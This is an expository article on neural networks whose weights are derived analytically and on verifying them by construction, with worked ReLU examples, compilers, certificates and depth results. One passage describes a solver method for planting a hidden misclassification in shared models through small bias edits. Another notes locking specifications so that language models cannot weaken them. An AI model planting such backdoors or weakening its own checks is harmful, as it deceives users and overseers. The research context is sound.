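# Verification by construction for neural networks with analytically derived weights

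## Neural networks whose weights come from a formula

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, assembled from many copies of one simple unit. What it computes depends on its weights, the numbers attached to the connections between units. Nearly every network in use today got its weights from training, in which a program adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs match a large set of examples or earn a high reward. An older and much rarer method is to state the function the network should compute, then work out weights that compute it. This method is attractive because the derivation might also serve as a proof of what the network does, which training does not supply. How far it can do so depends on details, starting with those of the unit.

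### Layers, attention and gradient descent

A neural network is built from neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a further number called the bias, and puts the total through a fixed activation function. A common activation function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a neuron with inputs 2 and −1, weights 3 and 4, and bias −1 has a total of 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, which ReLU leaves at 1. With a bias of −3, the total would be −1 and the output 0.

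A layer is a row of neurons that all receive the same inputs, each with its own weights. If W is the table of those weights and b the list of biases, the layer computes ReLU(Wx + b) for inputs x. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In the standard definition, given in Petersen and Zech's *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), the last layer has no activation function. The network needs the ReLU between layers to compute functions that bend. Without it, two layers would compute W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which multiplies out to a single weighted sum plus a bias, so adding more layers would still produce only flat functions.

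Large language models use the transformer, an architecture that holds one list of numbers for each position in a text. Ordinary layers treat every position separately, and attention carries information between them. Weight matrices compute a query, a key and a value from each position's list. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, scores each pair of positions by taking the dot product of one position's query and the other's key (multiply entry by entry, then add) and dividing it by the square root of the number of entries in the key. For each query, the softmax function then raises e to each score and divides by the total, which gives positive shares that add up to one. The output is the average of the values, weighted by those shares. With two positions, scores of 0 and 1.1 give shares of about a quarter and three quarters; if the values are 8 and 4, the output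 is about 5. No share is ever exactly zero, so anyone who derives attention weights by hand and wants one position to read from exactly one other has to make the right score much larger than the rest. Even scores of 20 and 0 leave the lower-scoring position a share of about two billionths.

Training tries to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network is, for instance the squared difference between the output and the right answer, averaged over the training examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, a network with one weight w and output w·x could be trained on a single example with input 2 and right answer 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The gradient is 2·(2 − 6)·2 = −16,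 so a step size of 0.1 moves w to 2.6 and the loss drops to 0.64. The next step moves w to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to 3.

Nobody specified multiplication by three. The network gets the example right, but "add four" would have fitted it equally well, so the outputs for other inputs are a guess. Petersen and Zech accordingly describe deep learning as a way to identify unknown input-output relationships, and they distinguish the average error on the training examples from the average error on new ones. They also point out that the loss of a deep network is generally not convex (not shaped like a single bowl), so there is no general guarantee that descent reaches the lowest point. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) likewise describes it as "the hope" that the network will compute the function accurately on new examples.

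### Two functions worked by hand

A network's weights can also be derived from a target function, the input-output rule that the network should compute. A specification consists of that rule and its domain, the set of inputs on which the rule must hold. A constructed network has weights derived from the target function, while a trained network has weights found by gradient descent.

Take the absolute value |x|, which strips a number of its minus sign, with all real numbers as the domain. *On the space-time expressivity of ResNets* (2019) lists it among the well-known functions that a ReLU network expresses exactly:

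|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The weights can be read directly from the formula. The hidden layer has two neurons, with weights 1 and −1 and no bias, and the output adds them with weights 1 and 1. For x = −3, the neurons output 0 and 3, which sum to 3. For x = 5, they output 5 and 0, which sum to 5. A short argument proves that the network computes the absolute value of every real number, which testing individual inputs cannot do. If x is zero or more, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so the sum is x. If x is negative, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so the sum is −x. These are the two cases in the definition of the absolute value.

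The maximum of two numbers takes slightly more thought. Huybrechs (2025), in *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks*, reads ReLU as a tiny program: if the input is at least zero, return it; otherwise return zero. The maximum is also a program of this sort: if a ≥ b, return a; otherwise return b. Subtract b from both branches. The test becomes a − b ≥ 0 and the branches become a − b and 0, which is ReLU(a − b) to the letter. Adding b back gives

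max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

In a strictly layered network, the standalone b term must pass through the hidden layer, where a single ReLU would set it to zero whenever it was negative. Huybrechs therefore uses two neurons to represent it as b = ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b), which brings the hidden layer to three neurons.

| a | b | ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(b) | ReLU(−b) | output: first + second − third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
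| 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| −5 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Larger networks come from joining such pieces. *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (2018) notes that the maximum of n numbers needs a chain of n − 1 of these units. Huybrechs pairs the maximum with a matching minimum and arranges the pairs in the pattern of a known sorting procedure, producing a network that sorts 16,384 numbers exactly. The method is limited because a ReLU network can compute only continuous functions made of flat pieces, so it can only approximate a curve such as x².

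The two-case argument for |x| uses only the weights, so it would also hold for a trained network if gradient descent happened to stop at exactly 1, −1, 1 and 1. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (2026) opens with the general point that the representation does not depend on where the parameters came from. The derivation provides a stated function to compare the network with and, in small cases like these, weights few and round enough for a person to follow the comparison.

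### From logical neurons to language models

Researchers constructed neural networks by hand before they trained them. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated the neuron as an all-or-none switch with a threshold, held the wiring fixed, and sought a net that "will behave in a specified way". One of their examples is an illusion in which a cold object that touches the skin for just a moment feels warm. They first wrote the required behaviour as a logical formula. The heat neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one time step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago; the cold neuron fires if the cold receptor fired on both of the last two steps. They then built the net from the innermost bracket of the formula outwards. Learning became central with Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, but design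 by hand continued alongside it for decades. In 1998 Yann LeCun still described the usual image recogniser as a trainable classifier on top of a feature extractor that was often entirely hand-crafted, a passage that Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, compares with current work. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, trace the history of construction through the same years: Towell and Shavlik compiled rules into starting weights in 1994 and then trained them; Siegelmann and Sontag gave exact constructions for recurrent networks (which feed their own state back in) in 1995; and RASP, a small programming language fitted to the transformer, appeared in 2021, followed by the compiler Tracr in 2023. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (November 2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, reported that the language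 model GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of small game-playing networks from scratch.

### What a derivation can start from

The most direct approach is to start from a formula, as both hand-worked cases do. Proofs in approximation theory that give every weight explicitly for a whole class of functions also take this approach. *Constructive Universal Approximation and Memorization by Deep Networks* constructs the weights without any optimisation procedure and estimates how deep the network has to be for suitably smooth target functions.

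Other methods use a compiler, such as Tracr or the later ALTA, to translate a program written in a fixed language into network weights. Once somebody has done the hard work of designing the compiler, it translates each new program mechanically. In *The New Compiler Stack*, a survey of language models in compiler work, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) classify translation into neural network weights as code translation, alongside translation from a programming language into assembly code.

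An engineer can also compute weights from samples of a known function. The Neural Engineering Framework, a method from computational neuroscience, evaluates the target function at many points and uses least squares to find the connection weights that minimize the total squared error. Because the function is known, the engineer can sample it wherever and as often as needed, then check the network against it between the sampled points.

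The newest methods start from a specification in plain language. Takehi and colleagues named this practice weight-space programming, and *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) defines it as a language model reading and writing weights under the guidance of such a specification, with no optimiser. In the work of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the model writes a short Python program that sets every weight, which they concede is close to compiling. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) suggests that the language model first finds a symbolic solution and then expresses it as weights. Some evidence for this comes from 21 language-task models that Takehi and colleagues released, in which 99% of the parameters were exactly zero and 95% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. Gradient descent does not normally produce such values. The difference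 from compilers still matters for proof. Code in a fixed language has one meaning, so a compiler's designer can try to prove once and for all that the translation preserves it. An English sentence may have several meanings, and a language model's reasoning about each new specification comes with no such proof.

### The same algebra without a known function

All of these methods start with a known target function. Extreme learning machines also calculate weights with a formula, but they fit those weights to training data instead. An extreme learning machine is a network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights are random and stay fixed. *Fast Learning in Quantitative Finance with Extreme Learning Machine* (2025) describes how the training inputs pass through the hidden neurons, whose outputs form a matrix H, and how least squares then gives the output weights β that bring Hβ closest to the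 training answers. This single linear calculation replaces gradient descent. *Modelling non-linear aeroelastic loads in long-span bridges with extreme learning machines* (2026) accurately describes the output weights as determined "analytically", but the word makes it easy to confuse this data fitting with exact constructions such as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A small example shows why it does not belong there. A network has two fixed hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and only their output weights c₁ and c₂ are unknown. The network must return 1 at x = −1 and 2 at x = 2. The first point requires c₂ = 1 and the second requires 2c₁ = 2, so both weights are 1, which gives the absolute-value network again. The calculation is the same whether the two answers came from evaluating |x| or from a table of measurements. If they came from |x|, the network is correct for every real number, by the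 argument already given. If they came from measurements, the same four weights are a guess, because the rule behind the table might be (x² + 2)/3. That rule also gives 1 and 2 at those two points, but at x = 4 it gives 6, while the network returns 4.

Practitioners who fit noisy data often add a penalty on large weights, equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights, which turns least squares into ridge regression. The bridge model includes such a penalty. In the small case, λ = 1 shrinks c₁ to 0.8 and c₂ to 0.5, and the network then misses even the two points used to compute its weights. The penalty can be sensible when the measurements are unreliable, but it only makes the network worse when the target is exactly |x| and the samples have no error.

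An extreme learning machine can be fitted with or without measured data. *A Neumann-Neumann Acceleration with Coarse Space for Domain Decomposition* (2025) uses no measurements. It uses least squares to fit the network to a known differential equation at points inside a region and to known conditions at points on the boundary. If the equation has only one solution, it determines the target function in advance, even if nobody can write that function as a formula. The network's behavior between the chosen points still needs a separate argument.

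Explicit weights are not enough for verification by construction either. *Constructive Universal Approximation and Memorization by Deep Networks* also constructs networks that memorise a given dataset, but the derivation can guarantee their outputs only on the points in that dataset. The same limit applies when a language model writes weights from a dataset. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables*, a model sees a complete dataset and writes out every weight as a literal number, without gradient descent, running code or testing the result. But a supervised learning problem, in the paper's words, "withholds the specification", so the network's outputs on unseen rows are predictions, and only held-out data can show how good they are.

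## What it means to call a network verified by construction

The phrase "verified by construction" adapts "correctness by construction", a term from software engineering. *Flexible Correct-by-Construction Programming* (Runge, Bordis and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which a programmer starts with a specification and an empty program, then fills in the program piece by piece. The specification has a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. Each step follows one of a small set of rules, and the programmer must prove certain side conditions before applying a rule. For example, to add an if-statement, they must show that the branches cover every permitted input and that each branch leads to the postcondition. Once no gaps remain, the proofs of the steps together prove the whole program correct. In post-hoc verification, programmers write the program first and look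 for a proof afterwards, and they often find that the program lacks the structure a proof needs.

The two-case argument for |x| already has this form. For networks in general, let f be the target function, D the domain and N the constructed network. N is verified by construction if its derivation includes a proof that

|N(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x in D

where ε is the error bound, a stated limit on how far the output can lie from the target. An exact network has ε = 0. A certificate is a finite proof or check that establishes this inequality on the whole domain.

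A claim that a network is verified by construction depends on f, D and ε as much as on the weights. For example, the four-weight |x| network provably computes the absolute value exactly, and it also provably approximates √(x² + 1) with an error of at most 1. The two functions differ most at x = 0, where the difference is 1.

Under this definition, the proof must come from the construction itself. The networks of Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not strictly qualify, because a language model wrote them without proving them correct and the researchers computed the certificates afterwards. The construction still reduced the computation needed for verification, because the weights were small integers or short binary fractions and few neurons were active at once. For example, one network tests whether a 16-digit card number has a valid check digit, and checking just 145 internal states was enough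 to cover all 10¹⁶ possible numbers. A looser definition that included such cases would probably be more useful in practice.

### Other kinds of assurance

Testing shows only that a network is right on the inputs tested. To measure how much testing can miss, Bhattacharjee and colleagues made 567 broken versions of their certified networks by changing a single weight in each. Tests on 20,000 random inputs per version exposed 525 of them and missed 42. Another of their networks finds shortest paths through a graph (a set of points joined by links). It passed every test on graphs of up to 200 points, but it is wrong for any distance of 4,097 or more.

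Verifying a network after its weights are set can establish the same inequality as verifying it by construction. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) presented the first proof that a network gives a correct output, within a tolerance, on every input of interest. The network estimates a camera's position and viewing angle from an image the camera takes. Anyone who only wants to rely on the output has no reason to care whether the proof came before or after the weights.

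A network is interpretable if people can work out how it works, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof. For example, doubling the weights going into a hidden neuron of the |x| network and halving the weight coming out leaves the function unchanged, because ReLU(2x)/2 = ReLU(x). Doing this by different amounts to a thousand neurons and then shuffling them would hide the design from readers, but the proof would still hold in exact arithmetic. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) used this kind of disguise on a recurrent network with several counters. Even so, GPT-6 Astra passed all 478 of the study's test instances that used constructed weights. On one group of trained weights, its average pass rate fell from 100% to 84% as the tasks became harder. It may therefore be possible to recover a lost design, but the result is only a hypothesis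 about the network until somebody checks it.

An existence theorem is weaker still, because it guarantees nothing about any particular network. George Cybenko proved that some network with one hidden layer approximates any given continuous function, but, as *An Algorithm for Approximating Continuous Functions on Compact Subsets* (2019) points out, he did not address how to find its weights.

### Five premises and a comparison

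Claims about constructed networks can be sweeping. For example, *Specifying exact circuit algorithms in universal transformers* presents a framework that lets transformers "perfectly solve" algorithmic problems of any length, with no training. A derivation like that gives people a network they can rely on only if five premises hold, and there is a serious objection to each.

1. The target function says what people want from the network. Often nobody can write such a function: in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), networks that a language model wrote to recognise handwritten digits averaged 49.6% accuracy, against 96.7% for a trained one. Where somebody can write it, they may write the wrong one, and an outdated tax schedule is as easy to certify as the current one.

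2. The ideal network, meaning the network as mathematics with exact real numbers, computes the target function on the domain, either exactly or within the error bound. But people and language models make mistakes in derivations, such as the single wrong constant that put every date in a calendar network off by one day. For compilers, *Compiling to linear neurons* (2025) adds that no theory yet settles what a correct translation into neurons would be.

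3. The running network, meaning the same network as a machine computes it, agrees with the ideal one and receives only inputs from the domain. But machines round numbers, and the weights do not stop anyone from entering an unsuitable input. One of the networks that Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified counts the hydrogen atoms in a molecule; if an atom has more bonds than chemistry allows, it returns zero hydrogens for that atom without any warning.

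4. The guarantee holds through every layer and every repeated step. But an error too small to matter in one layer enters the next layer as part of its input, and a network that feeds its output back into itself can enlarge the error each time.

5. The guarantee still holds after somebody joins the network to learned parts. But those parts usually have no specification of their own, so they may send the constructed part inputs from outside its domain, or overrule a correct output.

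A derivation on paper mainly addresses premise 2. Premises 3 to 5 need further proofs about arithmetic, repetition and surroundings. Premise 1 is a judgement about what people want, which mathematics cannot settle. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes similar gaps between a specification, its implementation and the real world, and presents them as a substantial difficulty for all formal methods.

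The camera network is a trained network with the same guarantee, so advocates of construction would be wrong to claim that trained networks cannot have it. That claim also does not follow from the five premises. It is more plausible that trained networks usually lack a specification and are much harder to check. According to the same talk, even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal verification tools.

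Size confounds this comparison, though. The largest network in the suite that Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified has 194,618 weights, of which only 2,337 are nonzero. Comparing it with a language model of several billion weights gives only weak evidence about whether construction or small size made the proof possible. Simple weights are not enough to make verification easy, since the same researchers note that verifying ReLU networks is hard in general even if every weight is −1, 0 or 1. They credit the network's designed structure with keeping their checks small. A fair test would compare constructed and trained networks of the same size, with the same specification.

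### A network without its derivation

Jane Street, a trading firm, published a hand-built neural network and challenged readers to work out what it did. It took a short text and returned zero for almost every input. The designers had built it to compute the text's MD5 hash, a 128-bit number meant to be hard to reverse, and compare it with one stored number. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026) counted 2,721 layers. The solvers had only the weights, without the designers' knowledge of what each neuron did.

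Jane Street's account follows a university student named Alex, who saw that all the weights were integers and concluded that nobody had trained the network. He started with the last two layers. They handle the 128-bit number as sixteen bytes (whole numbers from 0 to 255) and test each byte v against a stored byte t:

h(v) = ReLU(v − t − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − t) + ReLU(v − t + 1)

If v equals t, this gives 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If v is three more than t, it gives 2 − 6 + 4 = 0, and the terms cancel in the same way for every whole number above t. For whole numbers below t, all three terms are zero. The network adds up the sixteen results and subtracts 15, so the total is positive only when every byte matches. This is a complete proof about two layers from the weights alone. It holds only for whole numbers, because a value halfway between t and t + 1 would score 0.5.

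The other layers were much harder. Alex translated the network into a large set of equations and inequalities over integers and gave it to a solver, which never finished. He then merged neurons that only copied a value or duplicated another neuron. This cut the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still did not finish. Next he worked out the largest value each neuron could reach. Many ranged only from 0 to 1, so he could switch to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The SAT solver reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000 and then got no further.

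In the end he guessed that the network computed a hash function, because a puzzle that defeats solvers probably contains a function designed to be irreversible, and the layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks, as they might for a hash. He fed in some text, computed several common hashes of it separately, and found that the MD5 hash matched the values reaching the second-to-last layer. He could read the stored hash from the biases, and a search through pairs of English words eventually found the phrase that produces it, "bitter lesson".

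None of this proved that the network always computes MD5, and it does not. Alex found that it gives the wrong hash for inputs longer than 32 characters. MD5 uses the length of the text in bits, stored as a row of bytes. A text of 48 characters has 384 bits, which is 128 + 1 × 256, so the bytes should be 128, 1, 0, 0. The network stored 384, 0, 0, 0 instead, although no byte can hold 384. Alex found this by matching the neurons to the variables of the MD5 algorithm and tracing the error to the first seven layers. He thought the error might be a clue and reported it to Jane Street, but learned that it was unintentional.

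The network accepts texts of up to 55 characters but computes the wrong hash for every text of 33 to 55 characters. It is therefore not verified by construction as an MD5 network for its full range of inputs, even though it was built from an exact, published algorithm. A derivation in the style of Runge and colleagues would have required a proof that each length byte stays below 256, and attempting that proof would have exposed the mistake. The network may well be exact on shorter texts, but a few matching hashes do not establish that.

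The derivation also helped only the people who had it. Alex spent days working out which neurons corresponded to which variables. The designers could have published this correspondence as a table, which would have let an outsider check the network block by block.

### Weights chosen by a solver

A solver can also set weights so that a network is certain to give chosen outputs on a finite list of inputs. In *Incorrect by Construction*, Papusha, Wu and colleagues (2020) started with a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They chose ten images, one of each digit, that the network had to keep classifying correctly, and an image of a 1 that it had to classify as a 7. They then used z3, a widely used solver for logical and arithmetic conditions, to search for changes to the biases that met all eleven conditions without moving any bias by more than 0.25.

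The method changes only the biases because these enter each neuron's total by addition. The solver then needs only linear arithmetic, plus a choice for each ReLU between its zero and positive sides. Changing weights in several layers would require multiplying unknowns together. Even so, the problem contains a full copy of the network for each image, and z3 took four hours. The method either finds suitable biases or proves that none exist within the limits.

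The result meets the definition of verified by construction if the domain is those eleven images. It guarantees nothing about any other image. Overall accuracy fell from 93.0% to 87.4%, averaged over two choices of images, and accuracy on 1s fell from 97.6% to 73.9%. The target function also included a deliberate error, so the network is guaranteed to make a mistake. Papusha and colleagues warn that someone could use the method to plant errors in freely shared models, and that the small changes to the biases may be hard to detect.

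*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) shows how to impose conditions on infinitely many inputs as well as on a finite list, such as every image on the line from a clear digit to the same digit in fog. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and is linear within each one. If the outputs at a region's corners satisfy a set of linear limits, so do all the outputs between them, so only finitely many points need checking. Changing a weight normally moves the borders of the regions, so Sotoudeh and Thakur split the network into two copies: one determines which neurons are active, and the other computes the values. They change only one layer of the second copy, which keeps the borders fixed and makes the output at each point change linearly with the weights. In their small example, the output at 0.5 is −0.5 − 0.5Δ, where Δ is the change in one weight. To bring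 that output between −1 and −0.8, Δ has to lie between 0.6 and 1. A standard linear programming solver can find the smallest weight changes that satisfy all such conditions together.

A proven guarantee can still cover less than a full specification. For example, a proof that a collision-avoidance network will never turn an aircraft towards a nearby attacker rules out one dangerous answer but doesn't establish which of the remaining answers is right.

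### Whom to trust

Anyone who accepts a hand derivation without rereading it trusts its author, and the Jane Street network shows how that can go wrong. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* compares three ways to reduce this kind of trust in compilers. First, a compiler's author can prove that it preserves the meaning of every program it translates. A compiler that rejected every program would also count as verified, though it would be useless. Second, a separate validator can compare each output with its source. The compiler then needs no proof, but the validator does, because it "could itself be incorrect". Third, the compiler can deliver each program with a proof that the recipient checks, so only the checker needs to be trusted.

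Researchers have brought this last approach to neural networks because neural network verifiers are large, complicated programs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes directly verifying a mature verifier as nearly infeasible, and notes that checking its proofs helps only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier. A simple checker can also have faults. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the checker built into the verifier Marabou uses floating-point arithmetic, which can introduce rounding errors. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes avoiding these errors by writing certificates as exact fractions.

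The concern about tools is justified. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, reports defects in three proof checkers and five solvers, including z3, that can lead them to accept false conclusions. How much these defects matter depends on the kind of answer. If z3 finds biases for the eleven digit images, anyone can confirm them by running the network eleven times, but a report that no solution exists gives them nothing to test. Bhattacharjee and colleagues relied on z3 for this second kind of answer with their chess network, which detects check. Their proof amounts to a report that no permitted board makes the network wrong, so without a separately checkable proof, it depends on z3 being correct.

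Even a perfect checker can only compare a network with the specification it receives. Philipp has language models write all the code and proofs and locks each specification so that the models cannot weaken it, but he concedes that "a wrong specification can be frozen". His system therefore relies on human review of the specifications, as well as on a small proof-checking core and the programs that read the input files. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test of 30 new specifications similarly depended on reference solutions that the session running the study had written. Separate sessions wrote the networks, which makes a shared misreading less likely, but the check would still pass if a network and its reference solution contained the same misreading of a rule.

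## Building a network from a mathematical function, and how large it gets

A ReLU network can compute the absolute value and the maximum exactly, but it can only approximate a curve such as x². Reducing the error takes a larger network, which means more work to produce the weights, run the network and check it.

### Functions made of flat pieces

A function is continuous and piecewise linear if flat boundaries divide its inputs into finitely many regions, it equals a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant within each region, and the pieces agree where regions meet. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, proved that ReLU networks compute all of these functions and no others. They compute no others because a single ReLU is continuous and piecewise linear, and adding such functions or feeding one into another produces a function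 of the same kind. Proving that every such function has a network requires constructing one.

With one input, the construction uses one neuron for each bend, and the neuron's output weight is the change in slope at that bend. Suppose a tax is zero on the first 10,000 of income, 20% on the part between 10,000 and 50,000, and 40% on the rest. Then

tax(x) = 0.2·ReLU(x − 10,000) + 0.2·ReLU(x − 50,000)

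For an income of 60,000, the neurons output 50,000 and 10,000, so the tax is 12,000. Arora and colleagues also showed that a function with p pieces needs at least p − 1 neurons in a single hidden layer, so this three-piece schedule needs at least two.

For several inputs, Arora and colleagues used a theorem that Wang and Sun proved in 2005. Any continuous piecewise-linear function of n inputs is a sum of maxima, some of them with a minus sign, and each maximum compares at most n + 1 weighted sums. The median of three numbers is an example:

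median(a, b, c) = max(a, b) + max(b, c) + max(a, c) − 2·max(a, b, c)

For 3, 8 and 5 this gives 8 + 8 + 5 − 16 = 5. A network can compute each maximum by comparing values in pairs and keeping the larger of each pair, round after round, with one hidden layer per round. It computes all the maxima in parallel, and the output layer adds them up. Finding the maximum of n + 1 values takes log₂(n + 1) rounds, rounded up, so ten hidden layers are enough for any continuous piecewise-linear function of 1,000 inputs.

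### How few layers are enough

In 2021 Hertrich and colleagues conjectured that no network with fewer hidden layers than the tournament could compute the maximum exactly, however wide it was. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) disproved this in *Better Neural Network Expressivity* by computing the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, where a tournament needs three.

In July 2026, *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* extended the result to twelve numbers by computer search. The search looked for a combination of building blocks, each of which compares two sums of pairwise maxima. Since the order of the inputs doesn't affect their maximum, the researchers summed each block over all orderings, so they only had to check inputs sorted from smallest to largest. On sorted inputs, the maximum is the last number, and every pairwise maximum is whichever of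 the two comes later. This left a finite set of linear equations, which a computer can solve in exact fractions. The solution for six numbers uses four blocks, with coefficients 1/720, 1/360, −1/1440 and −1/360, while the solution for twelve uses 16,536 blocks. The researchers published the solutions with a separate program that checks them, so they can be verified without relying on the search.

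Three months later, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, proved that two hidden layers are enough for every continuous piecewise-linear function of any number of inputs. One hidden layer is not enough even for the maximum of three numbers, so two is the smallest number that works for all these functions. Their proof translates functions into solids. The maximum of n numbers corresponds to a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron, or the equivalent in higher dimensions). They assemble the simplex by adding and subtracting pyramids whose bases are slanted boxes, and two hidden layers can compute the function for each pyramid. Claude Code, running the model Opus 5.5, translated one version of the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

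The result is of little use for building networks, though, because the second layer becomes enormous. Zimmermann (2026), in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, gives a formula for the widths of a smaller version. For ten numbers, the formula gives 56 neurons in the first hidden layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second. A tournament needs four hidden layers but only 31 neurons in total. The computer search did better than the formula for ten numbers, but its solution still has 402 blocks, each summed over 3.6 million orderings. Much narrower two-layer networks may exist, since Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, proved only that the width at a fixed depth must grow faster than the number of inputs. Zimmermann also concedes that computing the explicit weights is intractable for large numbers of inputs, even though the proof defines them by a formula.

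Some of the weights also can't be stored exactly on a standard computer. The construction by Brunck and colleagues divides by n! (the product of all whole numbers up to n), so it contains fractions such as 1/3. An earlier theorem by Averkov, Hojny and Merkert implies that this problem is partly unavoidable, because two hidden layers cannot compute the maximum of ten or more numbers if all the weights are finite decimals. Standard computer number formats hold only fractions whose denominator is a power of two, and these are all finite decimals (1/8 is 0.125). A computer using these formats would therefore have to round some of the weights before running the network. The tournament needs only weights of 1 and −1, which don't have to be rounded.

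Depth can save many neurons in other cases too. For every whole number k, Arora and colleagues describe functions that a network with k² hidden layers can compute using k³ neurons, but that a network with only k hidden layers needs at least ½·k^(k+1) − 1 neurons to compute. When k = 5, 125 neurons are enough with 25 hidden layers, but a network with five hidden layers needs at least 7,812.

### Switches and logic gates

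A computer program is full of tests with yes-or-no answers, such as whether a number t is at least zero. The answer jumps from 0 to 1, which a continuous function cannot do. If t is always a whole number, however, the network has room to climb between −1 and 0, where no input ever falls:

1[t ≥ 0] = ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t)

The left side is 1 if t is at least zero and 0 otherwise. When t is zero or more, the right side is (t + 1) − t = 1. When t is −1 or less, both terms are zero. An input of −0.5 would give 0.5 instead of 0, so the proof covers only whole numbers. If inputs can be as close together as 0.001, the right side has to rise from 0 to 1 within a gap of that width, and the output weights grow from 1 to 1,000.

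Subtracting the test for t ≥ 1 from the test for t ≥ 0 leaves a test for t = 0, which is the three-neuron byte detector in the last layers of Jane Street's network. Logic gates follow in the same way. For x and y equal to 0 or 1:

| Gate | Formula |
|---|---|
| NOT x | 1 − x |
| x AND y | ReLU(x + y − 1) |
| x OR y | ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x + y − 1) |
| exactly one of x and y | ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1) |

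These gates are enough to build any digital circuit. To add binary numbers, for example, a circuit works column by column, adding two digits and the carry from the previous column. If their sum is s, the new carry is ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2), and the output digit is s minus twice that carry. Since s can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, checking four cases proves that one column is correct. Chaining 32 columns gives a network that adds any two 32-bit numbers, and applying the same proof to each column in turn shows that the network is correct for all 2⁶⁴ possible pairs.

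A network can also store a table of answers. For each row of the table, one neuron adds the inputs that should be 1, subtracts those that should be 0, and adds a bias so that the total is 1 minus the number of mismatches. The neuron therefore outputs 1 for its own row and 0 for every other row. This works for any function of n yes-or-no inputs and needs only one hidden layer, but it can take 2ⁿ neurons, about a million for 20 inputs.

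For some functions, a deep network can be far smaller than a shallow one. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, construct functions of n yes-or-no inputs that a network of constant width and depth n + 1 computes exactly. Any network of width w and depth d that does the same must have w^d at least proportional to 2ⁿ. With 100 inputs and a depth of five, the width must be at least roughly a million, ignoring the constant. The bound applies only to exact computation. If a tiny error is acceptable, a shallow threshold circuit of moderate size can compute the output.

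### A controller copied into a network

Exact representation is useful in engineering because some control laws are piecewise linear. In model-predictive control, a controller uses a model of the machine to plan its next few moves, carries out the first, then plans again. Suppose the model and the limits on the moves are linear, and the controller minimises a sum of squares. For a given combination of limits that the best plan reaches, the plan solves a set of linear equations, so the first move is a weighted sum of the current measurements plus a constant. Each such combination gives one linear piece of the control law. Karg and Lucia therefore proposed copying such laws exactly into ReLU networks, so that the controller does a quick calculation at each step instead of an optimisation.

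A small case shows how the proof carries over. A cart is x metres from its target and can move by u metres per step, with u between −1 and 1. Planning one step ahead, the controller minimises (x + u)² + u², which balances the remaining distance against effort. Without the limits the best move is −x/2. With them, the cart moves by −x/2 when it is within two metres of the target and by a full metre towards the target otherwise. The network is

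u(x) = 1 − ½·ReLU(x + 2) + ½·ReLU(x − 2)

At x = 1 this gives 1 − 1.5 + 0 = −0.5, and at x = 5 it gives 1 − 3.5 + 1.5 = −1. An engineer can prove that the law never commands a move of more than one metre, and that the cart always approaches its target, because each step either removes a metre from the distance or halves it. Starting from 5, the cart goes to 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on. The network computes the same function, so both proofs apply to it under the same assumptions. If the wheels slip and the cart moves less than the model predicts, the proof about its path no longer applies to the law or the network.

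### Squares, products and polynomials

For the curve x² on the interval from 0 to 1, Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, constructs an approximation with remarkably few neurons. The construction starts with a function shaped like a tooth, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

Applying g to its own output gives two teeth, because the output of the first g covers the whole interval twice, once going up and once coming down. Each further application doubles the number of teeth, so the result of s applications, gₛ, has 2^(s−1) teeth.

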